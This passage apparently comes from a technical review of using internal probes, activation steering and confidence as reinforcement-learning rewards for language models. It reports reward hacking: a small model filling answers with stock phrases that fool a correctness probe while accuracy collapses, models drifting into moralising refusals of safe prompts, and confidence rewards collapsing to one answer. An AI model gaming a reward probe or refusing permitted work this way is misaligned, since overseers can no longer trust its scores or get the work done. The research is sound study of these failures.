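Beigi and colleagues kept both the reward model and the auditor fixed during RLHF, and Prasad and colleagues similarly ran their probes on a frozen copy of the model. Wong and colleagues' probes instead read activations that training was changing. This difference is a reason to expect Beigi and colleagues' auditor to stay more reliable than Wong and colleagues' probes, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much it matters.

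## Can an internal signal serve as the reward itself?

When an internal signal makes up the whole reward, no other score corrects its mistakes. Developers might accept that risk for tasks that have no automatic test, such as writing a long factual answer. Checking every claim in the answer requires a person or a large model with web search, while a probe can score them using far fewer resources.

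### Reinforcement learning from feature rewards

Prasad and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They used it to train Gemma-3-12B to deal with its own false claims:

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a question about law, medicine or a similar subject.
2. One probe picks out the factual claims, and a second estimates the probability that each is false.
3. If that probability is at least 0.7, a new prompt tells Gemma that a grader has flagged the claim. Gemma then writes 32 short responses, each of which keeps, retracts or corrects the claim.
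4. A third probe scores the retractions and a fourth scores the corrections. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

The probes learned from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and found 23% of them false. Gemini also graded more than 600,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or retract false claims.

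The reward for a correction is the probe's estimate of the probability that it fixed the error, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Admitting a mistake is easier than fixing it, so retractions earn less:

retraction reward = 0.65 × (probability − λ)

The value of λ rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of the total. With λ at 0.1, a retraction with a probability of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.52, less than a correction with a probability of 0.6. A frozen copy of Gemma also checks the wording. Unreadable responses receive −0.2, while vague responses and those that keep the claim receive 0.

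The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations, which has three parts. The counts below are averages over three training runs, for answers that contained roughly 60 claims each:

| | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With its retractions and corrections inserted in the text | 9.6 | 35% |
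| Not counting the false claims these resolved | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest part comes from Gemma writing fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after reading its own corrections. This effect requires the probes to keep running while the model is in use, so someone who used only the trained weights would get the 10%.

Much of the improvement also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Gemma without further training had 31% fewer hallucinations when it used the same probes and its corrections were inserted in the text. Fine-tuning it on the graded responses raised this to 39%. In an earlier version of the experiment, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written ratings as the reward, and the model hallucinated more. They didn't repeat that run with the final method because of its cost. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated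 $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

The reward never credited the model for keeping a claim, a flaw that the probes did not cause. As a result, the trained model gave up virtually every true claim that the probes wrongly flagged, while untrained Gemma had defended 29 to 44% of them. This affected about one true claim per answer, and the 13% in the table already accounts for it. In about 3% of answers, a bad correction disrupted the text that followed. Asked about a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a detail, then said it knew of no such case, and then kept alternating between discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

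Scores on ten general tests changed little, apart from a two-point drop on one knowledge test. However, Gemini also judged the final results. Prasad and colleagues checked some of its labels by hand, but results from an evaluator outside the pipeline would be better evidence that the model had become more accurate, and not just better at producing answers that Gemini rates as accurate.

### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

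During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. To see why, split the effect of a weight update into two parts:

change in average score = effect of writing different texts + effect of scoring the same texts differently

If the probe reads the model being trained, an update can raise a text's score even when the text stays the same. If the probe reads a frozen copy, the same text always gets the same score, so the second part is zero. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) also uses a frozen copy for this reason when training a model that writes practice problems.

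Fel and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two models to give fewer harmful answers. A difference-of-means score for harmfulness supplied the whole reward, and a KL term kept the models close to their starting point. They compared this with an earlier method that adjusts the weights directly to change the activations a probe reads. The results for Mistral-7B were:

| | Harmfulness, 0 to 1 | New safe prompts answered | AUROC of the original harmfulness probe |
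|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Direct adjustment of the activations | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward read from the model in training | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Reward read from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

The frozen copy made little difference here. The probe was protected because training used its score only as a reward, and so had no direct way to adjust the activations. But Fel and colleagues ran each setting only once, and Wong and colleagues' probe, which also affected training only through the reward, became much worse at catching hacks in one run. A frozen copy rules out that kind of decline and requires only one extra pass through the model.

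Neither arrangement keeps the model's answers from getting worse. Fel and colleagues chose versions of the model that still answered at least 80% of one set of safe prompts, but the version trained with the frozen copy refused a third of new safe prompts. The other model, a Llama-3-8B without its usual refusals, still answered 81%, down from 89%. With further training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. This is ordinary overoptimisation, and it happened even though the model could not change how the frozen copy processed its answers.

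### A probe that made the model worse

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) describe a clearer failure in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student report. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a puzzle that requires combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A linear probe distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

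They then made the probe's score the only reward, starting once from a model that had already trained with an automatic checker and once from a model that had only imitated examples:

| Starting model | Probe score in training | Checker's score in training | Accuracy of the first answer in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the checker | 0.45 to 0.99 | 0.57 to 0.32 | 55% to 24% |
| Trained by imitation | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.30 to 0.17 | 29% to 7% |

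The report gives the losses as 25 and 22 points, but these figures come from different columns. On first-answer accuracy, the losses were 31 and 22 points.

The second model learned to sound careful, opening its answers with phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step" and filling them with words such as "therefore" and "verified". Before this training, right answers had contained more of these phrases than wrong ones, so the probe had learned to score the phrases highly. After training, every answer contained at least three kinds of stock phrase, and their number had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right. For example, the model was asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, and it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

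The lack of a frozen copy may have contributed to this. Yeung and Ramaswamy say the probe read a frozen model, but they reloaded that model from the latest checkpoint in every round, so it changed along with the model in training. However, the stock phrases were in the text, so a truly frozen copy would have processed them too.

RLFR may have held up better for other reasons. Prasad and colleagues trained their correction probe on about 490,000 attempts, most of them failures in the same format as the successes, so style alone would have been a poor way to tell them apart. Their KL penalty had 20 times the weight of the students' penalty, and a separate check rejected vague responses. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered, and the students tried the probe as a reward on only one task and one very small model.

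The student report also describes two ways of using the probe in training that did not make the model collapse. One method multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, which is at most 0.1 for a wrong answer, so a wrong answer could not earn more than 0.1 even with a high probe score. Accuracy on the first answer was 61%, compared with 58% for the checker alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The other method trained only on the four rollouts out of eight with the highest probe scores, and accuracy was 60%.

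They proposed a still more cautious use but didn't test it. A probe could predict the reward that a model would normally earn on a prompt, and training would subtract this prediction from the checker's reward to get the advantage. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the true average is 0.6, the advantages are 0.4 and −0.6. If the probe wrongly predicts 0.9, they become 0.1 and −0.9. The gap between right and wrong is still 1, so the model gains nothing by fooling the probe. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) implements this idea with a probe on the model's activations, which predicted the checker's average reward about as well as a separately trained model did, and often better.

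### ProFIL

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) also combines a probe with a checker. Its method, ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning), is meant to stop a model from writing more reasoning once it has settled on an answer. The paper calls this extra reasoning "reasoning theater".

To label examples, they cut off the model's reasoning after each step and told it to answer at once. If the first cut that gives the correct answer comes after step c of T, the surplus share is

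(T − c) / (T − 1)

If the answer is available after the fifth of 11 steps, this is 6/10. The labels require a known correct answer but no human judgement. A probe trained on the original model's activations recognised surplus steps with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 on four kinds of task.

During GRPO, a frozen copy of the original model reads each rollout, and the probe scores its steps. If the average score reaches a threshold, the rollout gets a reward of zero and an advantage of zero. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 each, and the probe flags one of them:

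| Rollout | Advantage without ProFIL | Advantage with ProFIL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, not flagged | +1 | +1.73 |
| Correct, flagged | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

Training no longer reinforces the long-winded answer, and it reinforces the concise one more strongly. As in RLFR, the frozen copy matters because if the probe read the model being trained, an update could lower the score of a long-winded answer without making it shorter.

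| | Outputs flagged, ordinary GRPO | Outputs flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35 of 131 | 10 of 131 | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 8 of 500 | 4 of 500 | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Using software tools, share of planning blocks flagged | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |

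Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11 to 100%, but the 100% reduction, on school mathematics, was from three cases in 500 to none. Only the programming result, where the flagged share fell from 0.267 to 0.076, is both large and based on more than a few cases.

The same probe shaped the training and measured the result, so GPT-4.1 also judged 100 programming answers from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It found no surplus reasoning in 49% of answers after ordinary GRPO and 73% after ProFIL. A second judge, which compared answers in pairs and allowed for their length, found the ordinary GRPO model's answer more padded in only 57% of programming pairs. The reduction in surplus reasoning is probably real but smaller than the probe's scores suggest. Shorter answers alone don't explain it, because a simple length penalty shortened the answers but raised the flagged share to 0.374.

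The effect on programming accuracy depends on how one measures it. The highest accuracy during training, using randomly sampled answers, rose from 30% to 37%. When the final models always chose the most likely next token, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 18.3%, or from 28 problems solved to 24. With one training run per method, a difference of four problems could easily be chance, but a real loss is also plausible. Wrong answers already get no reward, so ProFIL can only take reward away from right ones. On these problems, answers with high probe scores were right more often (33% of the top third, compared with 9% of the bottom third), so the filter may have removed many of the few successes the model had to learn from.

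To check that the model hadn't learned to fool the probe, Parekh and Goyal made new labels for the trained model's programming answers. The probe separated these answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.928 on held-out data before training. The new examples may therefore have been unusually easy to separate.

### Steering a judge with a few examples

Probes like these can need many labels, but a reward for a narrow purpose can need very few. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained reward probes on a frozen judge model using 500 responses. GPT-4o labeled whether each response met each item on a list of criteria, which cost about $2.43 in total. The reward then came from the probes' estimated probabilities.

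An activation reward model does without a probe and steers the judge instead. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) starts from up to 130 labelled examples and records the judge's activations on them, one for each attention head. It averages these over the examples and uses a search to find the heads that matter most. When the judge reads a new answer, the method puts the stored averages in place of those heads' activations. It then asks whether the answer meets the criteria:

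reward = probability that the steered judge says "Yes"

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, the steering method picked the better of two answers 77.2% of the time on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The same judge scored 72.0% without examples and 73.6% after fine-tuning on 130 examples. Steering with twelve examples reached 76.1%. GPT-4o, a larger model, scored 87.6%.

The differences were much larger on a test of known biases, where GPT-4o-mini had rewritten wrong answers to make them more appealing:

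| Right answer preferred over a wrong one that is | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, steered | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 1.4% | 78.4% | 3.9% |
| Formatted as a list or similar | 41.6% | 68.3% | 48.0% |
| More positive in tone | 88.7% | 96.7% | 92.4% |

Steering made the judge more robust to these flaws, but it used 80 examples of each. With another model as the judge, steering got the right answer only 49% of the time when the wrong one was longer, which is about chance. More importantly, nobody trained a language model on these rewards. The pairs of answers were fixed, whereas training would push a model toward weaknesses that the examples didn't cover. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe also did very well on fixed answers.

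### Confidence as the reward

The cheapest internal reward needs no labels at all. It pays the model for being confident, using the signals that can also serve to monitor it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare many versions, including these:

| Reward | Formula | How to raise it without being right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer matches the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 | Always give the same wrong answer |
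| Low entropy | −(average entropy per token) | Write predictable text |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all the tokens | Write less |

The last reward favours short answers because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003.

These methods make a model more certain of what it already tends to say. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" six times out of ten and "Sydney" four times. Majority voting gives "Canberra" a reward of 1 and "Sydney" a reward of 0. Training to the RLHF optimum with β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of "Canberra" by e^10, raising its share from 60% to more than 99.99%. If the model had started with "Sydney" six times out of ten, the same training would have made it almost certain of "Sydney". Majority voting strengthens the initial preference in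 this way, as He and colleagues prove, and they extend the analysis to other confidence rewards.

This helps when the model's first preference is usually right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, states that low entropy works as a reward only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability and its confidence correlates with correctness. Training can undermine the second condition, since confidence keeps rising whether or not accuracy does. In He and colleagues' experiments, every method first improved accuracy and then reduced it. The timing of the decline depended mainly on what the model knew at the start, and adjusting the training settings did not prevent the decline.

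The number of training problems matters too. He and colleagues found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding (2026) sets out to explain this finding in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. In the worst cases, a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters. Training on one problem strengthens its own majority answer, but it also moves parameters that affect every answer, such as a general preference for one number. In a simplified model with two possible answers and three samples per problem, the average push towards the majority answer is

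F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of that answer. While p is below about 0.79, a small push shared by all problems tends to grow. Above that, it shrinks. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to reach 0.79, so the shared push has more time to take over. In Ding's simulations, this happened once the number of problems passed roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096/F))

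Here λ is the strength of the shared parameters, and F is the initial push. If λ is 0.1, for example, a model that starts with p at 0.62 can train on about 490 problems, and one that starts with p at 0.70 can train on about 1,900. Doubling λ cuts both numbers to a quarter.

Ding then tested the idea on a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would fail, because the connections between problems changed during training. A bonus for giving varied answers across problems stopped the model from settling on a single answer, but other shared changes then became dominant and accuracy still suffered.

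Confidence rewards are still useful for small, specific sets of problems. He et al. recommend them for test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the questions it is about to answer. On small sets, training stayed stable even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

RLHF usually covers a wide range of requests, many without a single right answer. For those requests, agreement between samples is harder to define, and the model's confidence has little to do with quality. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes how rewarding likely text in creative writing pushes a model towards formulaic phrases and less variety, and adds a correction for this.
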